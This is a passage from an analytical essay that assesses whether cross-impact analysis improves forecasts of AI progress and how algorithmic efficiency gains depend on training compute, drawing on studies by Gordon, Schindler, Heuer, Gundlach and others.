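Filling in a cross-impact matrix is slow, but a language model can do it quickly. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context.

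The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each. It then gave 1,890 scores, one for the effect of each state on each state of the other factors. The experts had instructions to argue, criticise one another and avoid agreeing too quickly, but they had to settle on one answer for each item and explain it. They also rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. The program ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps, varying the scores at random with a standard deviation that ranged from 0.2 at the highest confidence to 1.5 at the lowest.

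Ordinary matrices cover only pairs of factors. To address this, the panel added a rule that fast permitting helps the electricity grid more when public acceptance is high. A panel on AI could add a similar rule that a new design helps more when training runs are large.

The results are also harder to interpret because the panel let some factors, including public acceptance and the strictness of policy, change at random between periods. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, chose one path from the simulations. In that path, climate policy tightens in 2045 because of one of these random changes, not because of the influence of other factors. Someone who reads only the story might easily mistake the tightening for a consequence of the matrix.

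Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a set of scenarios in days instead of months, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that readers can trace every score. However, they don't compare the scores with human experts' scores. The transcripts show the reasons given for a score, but not whether real specialists would have chosen it or whether it is accurate.

I also doubt that five simulated experts are much more useful than one. They share the same training and probably the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which would help somewhat. But all the models were probably trained on the same few published forecasts of AI progress, so a panel of them might repeat the guesses that a forecaster wanted to check.

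Neither Ross and Ross nor Koessler and Schuett estimate how compute, algorithmic efficiency, data and investment affect one another. Koessler and Schuett name hardware and algorithms as examples of what a matrix on AI progress could include, but they give no numbers for them, and their summary of the study by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey has none either. A cross-impact balance of the four trends, with three states for each, would need 108 scores, which one expert could supply in under two hours at a minute each.

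## Has cross-impact analysis made forecasts more accurate?

People have judged cross-impact analysis by its coherence, usefulness and accuracy. The judgments are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. The exercise is useful if participants learn something or plan better afterwards. The forecast is accurate if its probabilities turn out close to what happens, and it is worth the extra work only if a simpler forecast is less accurate.

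In the trials below, cross-impact analysis performed poorly on coherence, though its users liked it. None of the trials compared it with a simpler method on events whose outcomes the forecasters didn't already know, so they don't show whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

### Coherent judgments

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 chance that a chip shortage will happen by 2030 and a 0.6 chance that it won't. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between each probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Whatever happens, one probability is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 would lower the score to 0.50 either way. More generally, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every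 possible outcome.

So coherence improves accuracy, but only by 0.02 in this example. A forecaster who gives coherent probabilities of 0.9 to a shortage and 0.1 to no shortage still scores 1.62 if the shortage doesn't happen.

How a forecaster removes the inconsistency also matters. Changing only the second number, from 0.6 to 0.4, gives a score of 0.32 if the shortage happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, which is worse than the incoherent original. Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues (2011) studied the consequences of such revisions in *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities*, using a Monte Carlo method and a difference equation to adjust the initial probabilities. If two techniques both produce coherent numbers, a forecaster can tell which are better only by comparing them with outcomes.

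Schindler's 1979 demonstration at the US Naval Postgraduate School shows how incoherent people's answers can be. Nine officers and a civilian professor in a class on data analysis for naval intelligence considered an invented crisis in which fighting in southern Afghanistan spread to Iran and Pakistan. They proposed 29 events, ten of which were possible US responses. Schindler then asked them about the links among a smaller set of events and used their answers to calculate how likely each pair of events was to happen in each possible order.

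All fifteen pairs produced impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1, and some values were above 30. Schindler suspected that the questions were monotonous and badly worded, and that people lost track of their earlier answers. The participants also seemed to find it hard to treat events separately. When someone suggested an event, others often proposed a consequence of it or a response to it.

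But Schindler found some order in these answers. In seven of the fifteen pairs, the calculated values had a regular ranking in which outcomes with opposite causes mirrored each other. A random ranking would have this pattern about 1% of the time. Schindler concluded that people may reason consistently about how events affect one another without thinking in probabilities. He suggested either training them or asking them for something closer to a correlation.

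This is a reasonable suggestion but rather weak evidence. Schindler turned to the rankings only after the probabilities had failed, and the formulas that produced the values might have created some of the regularity. The rankings could also be consistent and still be wrong.

Nobody could have checked these forecasts against events, because they depended on a crisis that Schindler had made up. The Soviet Union did invade Afghanistan six months later, but Schindler had already put Soviet troops there in the scenario, so the matrix did not predict the invasion.

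Another internal check is whether the program gives stable results. Schindler cites a study by Johnson, who found that average probabilities settled within about 50 runs. For an event with a probability of 0.2, the standard error after 50 runs is still nearly 6 percentage points, which is larger than six of the eight changes in Gordon's policy tests on the chemical industry. More runs would reduce this random error but wouldn't correct a mistaken judgment. Johnson also warned that a statistically significant change in a probability may not matter for policy.

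### Satisfied users

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began testing unfamiliar methods of political analysis in 1973, after its director, William Colby, told it to experiment. *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978) describes the results. Heuer headed the CIA's division for methods and forecasting, which first tested cross-impact analysis by trying to forecast events in Rhodesia. The agency's Rhodesia specialists received the method very well, and Heuer thought it offered considerable promise for dealing with complex interactions.

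Heuer doesn't say whether the forecasts were right. The specialists' approval is also hard to interpret. Heuer says analysts typically started out sceptical of the division's methods or hostile towards them, and later judged the projects interesting and well worth doing. But the director was known to like the work, which "opened many doors—and minds" and may have made some of the reviews kinder.

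The same division did check another method against events. It tested whether a model of political violence, adapted from work by the political scientist Ted Gurr, could predict changes in the potential for violence in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia. Every month for six months, panels of experts updated their estimates of eighteen variables for each important political group in those countries. The results were mixed, and Heuer concluded that the model needed considerable changes. A check like this on the Rhodesia exercise would have been much more informative than the specialists' approval.

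Advocates of cross-impact analysis can reply that the method is for learning and planning, so accuracy is the wrong standard. Gordon values what experts learn from correcting their answers and calls breaking a forecast into parts "usually illuminating". In one of Gordon's examples, panelists in a computer-assisted exercise on the future of the European car industry, held in Geneva in 1990, quickly came to understand some important issues. Heuer likewise valued techniques that make analysts state their assumptions and trace the consequences of their judgments.

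Schindler seems to have taken a similar view when choosing which version of cross-impact analysis to demonstrate. The thesis lists fourteen criteria, including whether the estimates are consistent, whether a computer can run the method and how many calculations it needs, but not whether the method's earlier forecasts came true. Schindler said that final judgment on the method should wait for data from experiments or real use.

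People who use scenarios have also shown little interest in evaluating accuracy, according to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of over 100 books and articles that calls this kind of work foresight. They survey participants and count publications instead. For example, a year after a scenario workshop on farming in Mali, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships. But the researchers found only debatable evidence that anyone had changed in a fundamental way, and no obvious change in policy.

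People can also be wrong about whether a tool helps them. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Cross-impact analysis is a very different tool, but its users could make the same mistake.

The advocates' reply makes sense for a company that wants its managers to think about a chip shortage before it happens, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a predicted date for automated AI research. If experts learn from filling in a matrix, their later forecasts should improve, and researchers can measure whether they do.

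### Forecasts and outcomes

Gordon and Hayward tried their 1968 program on the future of transport and on a past decision whose outcome they already knew, the US deployment of the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to Schindler, they took the events from published work, expert interviews and their own opinions, and made all the estimates themselves.

This knowledge could have influenced almost every choice they made. Apart from an adjustment for time delays, their program changed a probability P by the rule

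new P = P + s × P × (1 − P),

where s is the strength of the effect, from −1 to +1. An event with a probability of 0.20 rises to 0.36 after one helpful event at full strength, to 0.59 after two and to 0.83 after three. Someone who knows what happened can easily think of three helpful events and judge their effects to be strong, without any intention to cheat. The trial can therefore show that the program is able to reproduce a plausible history, but it provides almost no evidence that the method could have predicted the deployment.

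The rule also had a flaw that affects forecasts of the future, because the program left the other probabilities unchanged when an event failed to happen. Suppose an expert's actual forecast for event A is 0.20, and event B has an even chance of happening and would raise A to 0.36. If the program decides B first, A's average probability becomes 0.28, because nothing lowers it when B fails to happen. The program therefore raises the probability of an event that many others would make more likely, even if the expert has already allowed for their effects.

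In the transport exercise, fast underground trains gained more probability than any other means of transport. Gordon and Hayward took this as a sign that changing tastes and new technology might favour such trains. But some of the gain may have come from the flaw, which they considered an oversimplification. Gordon's later procedure corrects the flaw by adjusting separately for events that don't happen.

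A later study could have provided a better test. In 1974 the French consultancy SEMA examined events that could affect air traffic at Paris up to 1990. Gordon used the study to illustrate the method in 1994, after that period had ended, but did not compare its results with what happened. The deadlines for the Rhodesia and European car industry forecasts have also passed. Anyone who found the original probabilities could score them alongside a simple forecast based only on what people knew at the time.

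Even then, the evidence would be limited. A study with twenty events provides fewer than twenty independent tests, because one oil crisis or change of government could decide the outcomes of many of the events.

### Are conditional judgments more accurate?

Without direct tests, the case that cross-impact analysis improves accuracy depends on the assumption that people judge the parts of a forecast better than the whole. Gordon called this assumption unproved and listed it among the questions that needed research.

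There is a statistical reason why breaking a forecast into parts might help. An expert can estimate the chance of a capability by 2030 directly, or calculate it from three judgments:

P(capability) = P(shortage) × P(capability|shortage) + P(no shortage) × P(capability|no shortage).

Suppose every judgment, including a direct estimate of the capability's probability, has a typical error of 0.10, the errors are independent, and a chip shortage has a 50% chance. If the expert knew that chance exactly, the errors in the estimated chances of the capability with and without a shortage would partly cancel, and the calculated probability would have a typical error of 0.07. But the expert also has to estimate the chance of a shortage. If a shortage would lower the chance of the capability from 0.8 to 0.2, an error of 0.10 in the estimated chance of a shortage changes the result by 0.06. The typical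 error of the calculation is then 0.093, only slightly less than the direct estimate's 0.10.

Breaking up a forecast reduces random error least where the link between two events is strongest. It doesn't help at all if an expert is equally overoptimistic about every part. In a chain of events, the errors can grow. If each of four steps has a true probability of 0.7 but the expert always says 0.8, the estimated chance of completing all four is 0.41 instead of 0.24.

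Research on forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and organisers score the results, gives some evidence that structured thinking improves accuracy. According to fp21, untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and those with an hour of training 41%. In another experiment, forecasters who worked through similar past cases in a structured way were accurate 46% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. Those who thought of several cases or had direct experience of one were accurate 60% of the time. Unprompted, people avoided the technique because it was hard work. But comparing past cases is quite different from estimating conditional probabilities, so these results only show that some kinds of structure help.

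Other findings weaken the argument that specialists know things that can't be learned from data. In the studies fp21 reviews, professionals with expertise in a region predicted events there no better than other professionals, and people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders. A specialist in export controls might still understand the effects of a ban better than a generalist, but an organiser shouldn't assume so. The organiser can check this by asking specialists questions from their field whose answers the organiser already knows, and seeing how well they judge their own uncertainty.

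Cross-impact studies often collect judgments with the Delphi technique of repeated questionnaires, which may not be the best method either. fp21 finds that Delphi improves accuracy about as much as other ways of organising a group, most of which are quicker. Schindler cites an earlier review that recommended instead that experts make their own estimates, discuss them face to face, and then make new estimates alone.

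Forecasts about AI can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey in which researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap is reasonable, because automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. But they also note that different wordings can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even for the same definition. Experts filling in a cross-impact matrix on AI would probably be just as sensitive to wording, and the organiser would have to word a question for every cell.

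Models of political conflict also show that relationships estimated from past data can stop holding. A CIA-sponsored task force built a four-variable model to predict which countries would become unstable. According to fp21, the model identified 86% of the cases of instability from 1995 to 2004 but only 35% of those from 2005 to 2014. The causes of instability had apparently changed. A measured relationship between compute and algorithmic progress could fail in the same way once AI does much of the research.

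### The lack of validation in AI forecasting

Economic models and simple extrapolations of AI progress have hardly been tested either. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, say influential models usually come from one person or a small team. Other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. Biological Anchors received thoughtful criticism, but Sarma and colleagues find few competing models that could show how much the results depend on one team's choices. They compare the field to early climate projection.

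Forecasts of AGI are especially hard to score because AGI would arrive only once and, by the review's definition, hasn't yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Shorter-range forecasts can be scored sooner, but someone who can predict next year's test results may still be bad at predicting AGI.

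Forecasts can also affect what happens. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that chip companies planned to meet. If investors believe a forecast of fast AI progress, they may pay for the chips that make it come true. A forecast that succeeded in this way would be weak evidence that the forecaster understood how the trends interact.

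Sarma and colleagues also argue that forecasts would be more useful to governments if they answered conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy. Cross-impact analysis tries to answer such questions, but the review's call for conditional forecasts isn't evidence about which method produces good ones.

### A test for AI forecasts

A test of interactions in AI forecasts could use only the data available at a past date, say the end of 2022. One forecaster would project compute, spending, data and some measure of capability separately. Another would use the same starting data but include how these four factors affect one another. A researcher would then score both forecasts against what happened in each later year.

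The data have to be the estimates available in 2022, because researchers have since revised many of them. The capability measure must also have existed then, which rules out METR's time horizon, for example.

The test should score the joint outcome as well as each separate one, because correctly linking two outcomes may not improve the forecast of either one alone. Suppose two forecasters each give a 0.3 chance that compute grows slowly and a 0.3 chance that algorithms improve slowly. One treats the two as independent, while the other thinks that if compute grows slowly, the chance of slow algorithmic progress rises to 0.7.

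| Outcome | Probability, separate forecast | Probability, linked forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Only compute slow | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Only algorithms slow | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Neither slow | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The two forecasts get identical scores on compute alone and on algorithms alone. A researcher can compare them on the joint outcome with the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the linked forecast scores 0.85 higher if both trends are slow, 0.22 higher if neither is, and 0.85 lower if only one is.

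If the linked probabilities are right, the average advantage is 0.16 per case, but single cases vary by much more than that. A test would need about 45 independent cases for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. AI has had around fifteen years of good data, and one year isn't independent of the next. A single test starting in 2022 therefore couldn't settle the question, even with perfect data.

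A practical test would include technologies other than AI. For solar panels, batteries, memory chips and gene sequencing, a researcher could make forecasts using only the data available at each of several past dates, then test whether including links among investment, production and performance made them more accurate. This would show only whether such links tend to help with technologies in general, but it would be much better evidence than the Minuteman trial.

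The cases also need to include periods when a trend broke. When all the trends continue, linked and separate forecasts can be almost the same, so the test would show no difference. A US Defense Department project on political crises had a similar problem. According to fp21, for rare events such as rebellions, predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before gave over 90% accuracy. That rule, by definition, predicted none of the changes, while the project's best model predicted 56% of them. A fair test would also count false alarms, since a forecaster who always predicts a break will catch every real break.

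Hindsight is harder to remove when people make the judgments, because an expert asked today to fill in a matrix as of 2022 knows about the AI boom that followed. A language model trained only on text from before the freeze date wouldn't know about it, but would be much weaker than current models. fp21 reports that a combination of twelve models did about as well as the human crowd in a forecasting competition in late 2023, and that an AI system came eighth in another in 2025. Models from 2022 would probably be poor substitutes for a panel of experts. Testing on past data works best for fixed rules, such as a formula that estimates each link using only earlier data.

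To test experts, a researcher would have to ask them about the future and wait for the outcomes. The best design is probably a randomised experiment with three groups. The first forecasts each trend directly, the second fills in a cross-impact matrix before forecasting, and the third spends the same amount of time reading and discussing the evidence before forecasting. If the matrix group beats the direct group but not the discussion group, the gain comes from the extra time, not the matrix. The experiment would also test the advocates' claim that people learn from the exercise. The researcher should also score the average of the direct and matrix-based forecasts, because in two studies that fp21 reviews, the average of human and statistical predictions beat either alone.

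For a small number of events, a conditional tree would be a good alternative to the matrix. The expert first gives the chance that compute grows slowly, then the chance of slow algorithmic progress if it does and if it doesn't, and then the chance of reaching some capability in each of the four resulting cases. These seven probabilities can't contradict one another, and they can represent the judgment that slow compute growth matters more when algorithmic progress is also slow. But the number of probabilities rises quickly with the number of events. Ten events would need 1,023, while the matrix would need 90 judgments and ten initial probabilities.

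Even a well-run experiment would leave some of the judgments untested, because a researcher can score a conditional forecast only if its condition happens. If experts estimate how a war over Taiwan would affect chip production, and there is no war, nobody learns whether they were right. If each condition had a 5% chance of happening, a researcher would need about 900 cases to get 45 that could be scored. Estimating the effects of rare events is one of the main reasons to ask experts at all, but a track record for those estimates would take the longest to build.

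## Do algorithmic gains depend on the amount of compute?

Some algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for training by the same proportion at every scale, but others, like the transformer, save a larger proportion as training runs grow. A method that halves the compute needed for a small run may therefore not halve it for a run 100,000 times larger. This also means that part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress is an effect of larger training runs.

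### Efficiency as a function of compute

Let A(C) be the efficiency factor for a run of C FLOP, so that the run performs as well as one of C × A(C) FLOP with the old method. Suppose a new design has a factor of 2 at 10^20 FLOP and 10 at 10^25. If the factor grows smoothly in between,

A(C) = 2 × (C / 10^20)^0.14,

and each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 38%.

A run of 10^25 FLOP using the design is worth 10^26 FLOP. A developer who tests the design at 10^20 FLOP and assumes the factor is fixed will expect the run to be worth only 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth as much.

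The error also affects growth rates. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, developers go from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP in about seven years. Anyone comparing each year's models with the old design will measure algorithmic progress of 0.1 OOM (25%) a year, even though no new algorithms have been invented since the first year. If compute growth halved, the measured rate of progress would halve too. If compute stopped growing at 10^23 FLOP, the factor would stay at 5.3.

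This design has a k of 0.14 in the earlier equation, growth of A = s + k × growth of training compute. The link between growth in training compute and growth in A would exist even if extra chips did not help researchers find new ideas.

### Estimating progress from past models

For years, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provided the standard estimate of algorithmic progress. It extended an ordinary scaling law by letting efficiency grow exponentially with the calendar date. The halving time of about eight months mentioned earlier (95% interval 5 to 14) amounts to a gain of about 22,000×, or 4.3 OOM, from 2012 to 2023. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance.

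Their model has no term for scale-dependent efficiency. Because compute rose steadily over the period, gains from larger training runs would look like gains over time. The model also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who later wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject, concedes that this assumption is clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The essay gives a much wider interval for the estimate, from 1.5× to 64× a year.

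A forecaster who takes this model literally will have algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000× gain. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights), changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

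| Component | Newer version | Older version | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function applied to each unit's output | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of word order | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Rescaling of signals | before each layer | after each layer | 1.87× |
| Rule for adjusting the weights | AdamW | SGD | 1.67× |
| Schedule for the size of adjustments | cosine | inverse square root | under 1.05× |

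If the savings from each component multiplied, the older transformer would have needed 3.55× the compute with every component reverted except the weight-adjustment rule. When the team tested this, it needed only 1.33×, or 2.7× when comparing individual training curves instead of fitted ones. The team suggests that parts designed for one system work badly in another, much as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

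Similarly, the modern transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the older LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×. The team then multiplied the 7.9× by published estimates for improvements it hadn't tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only a few of their component networks for each piece of text), about 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. The result was about 76×, roughly 1/290 of 22,000×.

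### Extrapolating to the frontier

To test whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. As compute (C) grew, the reducible part of the error fell as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. The ratio of the exponents is 1.39, so an LSTM needs 10^1.39, or about 24, times more compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times more compute. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to a k of 0.39.

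The older transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close enough to the modern transformer's that the team treats improvements since 2017 as independent of scale. Replacing SGD with AdamW also made little difference to the exponent.

The gain from another change, in how developers divide compute between model size and data, also depended on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan tested but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gap from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn.

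They then extrapolated everything to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The algorithmic gains total 3.5 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The two changes whose gains depend on the amount of compute make up 88% of that total, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× expected from Moore's law over ten years.

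The extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the error at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value. The conference version of the paper reported 6,930×. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the total across this range, so the conclusion that algorithmic gains depend on scale is much more certain than any particular multiple.

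The rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume a constant 2× advantage over those. A forecaster who uses a scaling law fitted to transformers has already included the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, so adding an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs would count that advantage twice.

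### Newer improvements

The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary "dense" models probably depends on scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that this advantage grows with compute as a power law. They predicted that a suitable design would be more than 7 times as compute-efficient as a dense model at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this and similar work to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale.

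Researchers are still finding improvements that save more at larger scales. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) added layers to a model partway through its training. This reduced the compute needed by 1.55× at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8× at 1.2×10^21, and they project 2.7× at 10^25. These figures imply a k of only about 0.05 from 10^20 to 10^25, much lower than the transformer's. They also note that improvements with a constant factor are more common. One example is Muon, a newer rule for adjusting weights, which saves about 40% across scales.

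*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that general properties of current language models fix the scaling exponents, so better data and design change only the coefficients. If this is right, the next improvements will save the same proportion of compute at every scale until someone finds a fundamentally different kind of model. The gains that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues measured are evidence against a strict version of this view, although the largest run that tested them used only about 10^21 FLOP.

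Other algorithmic gains, such as those from data filtering, shrink as compute grows. Developers usually filter web text and train on the best of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared five filters with no filter on a sample of 670 million tokens (words or parts of words). Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with a lot, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. They predict that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. That is thousands of times more compute than any known training run has used, so filters will remain useful for some time, and for longer if compute growth slows.

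### Recent estimates of the rate

Newer studies disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given result is falling.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, in training runs of at most 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed by 12× and better models by 3.7×. Together they reduced it by about 15×, or 1.57× a year, well below the 44× product of the separate gains.

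*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

Estimates based on test scores are mostly higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts models from many tests on one scale, gives 6× a year, according to Epoch AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives 16× to 60×. A reply to that essay on the forum LessWrong attributes its high estimates mainly to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with far less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the falling price of running open models and, after removing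 the effect of cheaper hardware, estimates about 3× a year. That figure is for the cost of using models, not of training them.

The training estimates are lowest for small runs and old performance levels, as we would expect if gains depend on scale. But the higher estimates also include some improvements made after the main training, so the difference isn't entirely due to scale.

Those later improvements may be large. Epoch AI lists individual techniques with gains equivalent to 5× to 30× more training compute. On science and mathematics tests, it puts the gain at roughly 10× for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models also cost much more to run. These gains are one-off, and developers publish too little about the compute they use at this stage for anyone to estimate an annual rate of improvement.

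Forethought thinks that the gain from reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, probably depends on scale. Developers can reward a model only for problems it solves, and small models solve too few. But no study has measured how the gain changes with compute. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that at least some recent progress didn't need larger training runs.

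### If compute growth slows

In the earlier example, the growth of training compute halves, from 0.7 to 0.35 OOM a year. Before the slowdown, algorithms had been improving by 1.0 OOM a year. The effect on that rate depends on k.

Forethought offers another estimate based on an earlier version of the MIT figures. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× for runs that grew with the frontier, but only 155× for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. About half of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, therefore depended on growing compute. Applying that share to the current rate gives a k of 0.71.

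| Assumption about k | k | Algorithmic growth after the slowdown (OOM a year) | Growth of effective compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress depends only on the date, as in Ho and colleagues | 0 | 1.00 | 5.4 OOM |
| Dependence as in Chen and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.98 | 5.3 OOM |
| Dependence as strong as the transformer's | 0.39 | 0.86 | 4.9 OOM |
| Half of progress depends on compute, as in Forethought | 0.71 | 0.75 | 4.4 OOM |

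Effective compute differs by a factor of ten between the top and bottom rows. Even the bottom row may be too optimistic, because almost all of the 155× came from the invention of the transformer. Without another invention of that size, progress at a fixed scale would be much slower.

A complete halt in compute growth would be a harder test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts two formulas for capability, A × T and min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Both formulas fit the past if A and T have grown together. If T stops growing, capability keeps rising as A grows under A × T, but under min(A, T) × T it stops rising once A exceeds T.

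The same paper also gives a reason to doubt the pessimistic formula. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they could look for methods that work at a fixed scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, expect this shift if hardware supply levels off. Forethought adds that different methods may become useful at each new scale, so past progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence about how much progress researchers could make at 10^27.

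Developers also keep the scale they already have when growth in compute slows. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained under export controls in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best in large runs, and its run was large enough to benefit from them.

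A slowdown in compute growth would probably affect the best models more than small ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the training compute of top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000×, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed only about 7.5×. Better methods explained a much larger share of the progress in small, efficient models.

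### What small experiments can miss

Developers test ideas in small runs because large ones are expensive. If an idea's benefit grows with scale, a small run may underestimate it. Sanderson and colleagues tried several well-known improvements on a small model. Those they had classified as dependent on compute made no difference or slightly harmed performance, though such improvements tend to be the most valuable ones in large models. A researcher relying on this test would have rejected them.

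Some improvements have a measurable benefit only in large training runs. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has helped keep large runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so solving them saves no compute at that scale.

Poor tuning can also hide an effect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They couldn't find a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and kept most other settings fixed, so poor tuning could have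 distorted their exponents in either direction.

Thorough tuning makes small experiments much more useful. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on rescaling signals before each transformer layer rather than after it. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with runs of at most 134 million parameters. But their fitted curves gave conflicting predictions for much larger models. Rescaling before each layer stayed ahead if both designs were assumed to have the same minimum possible error, but rescaling after eventually won if each was assumed to have its own minimum. The small runs were not enough to determine which assumption was right.

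Many useful ideas still don't need large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100 chips, or with only as much total compute as was used to train GPT-2. But this count weights minor adjustments and major new designs equally, so the half that needed more compute could account for most of the gains.

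## Does slower compute growth slow algorithmic research?

A chip shortage would keep labs from making the gains that require larger training runs. Researchers could also run fewer experiments, so they might find new methods more slowly. How much more slowly depends on whether researchers, human or AI, can make up for the missing experiments.

### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers can't make up for them at all. They start by making METR's time horizon depend only on effective compute:

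time horizon = constant × (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^γ.

They then use the ideas equation with research compute as its only input. Once growth has settled down, this gives

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of research compute.

If labs keep dividing their compute between training and research in the same proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate. The two equations then combine into

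growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

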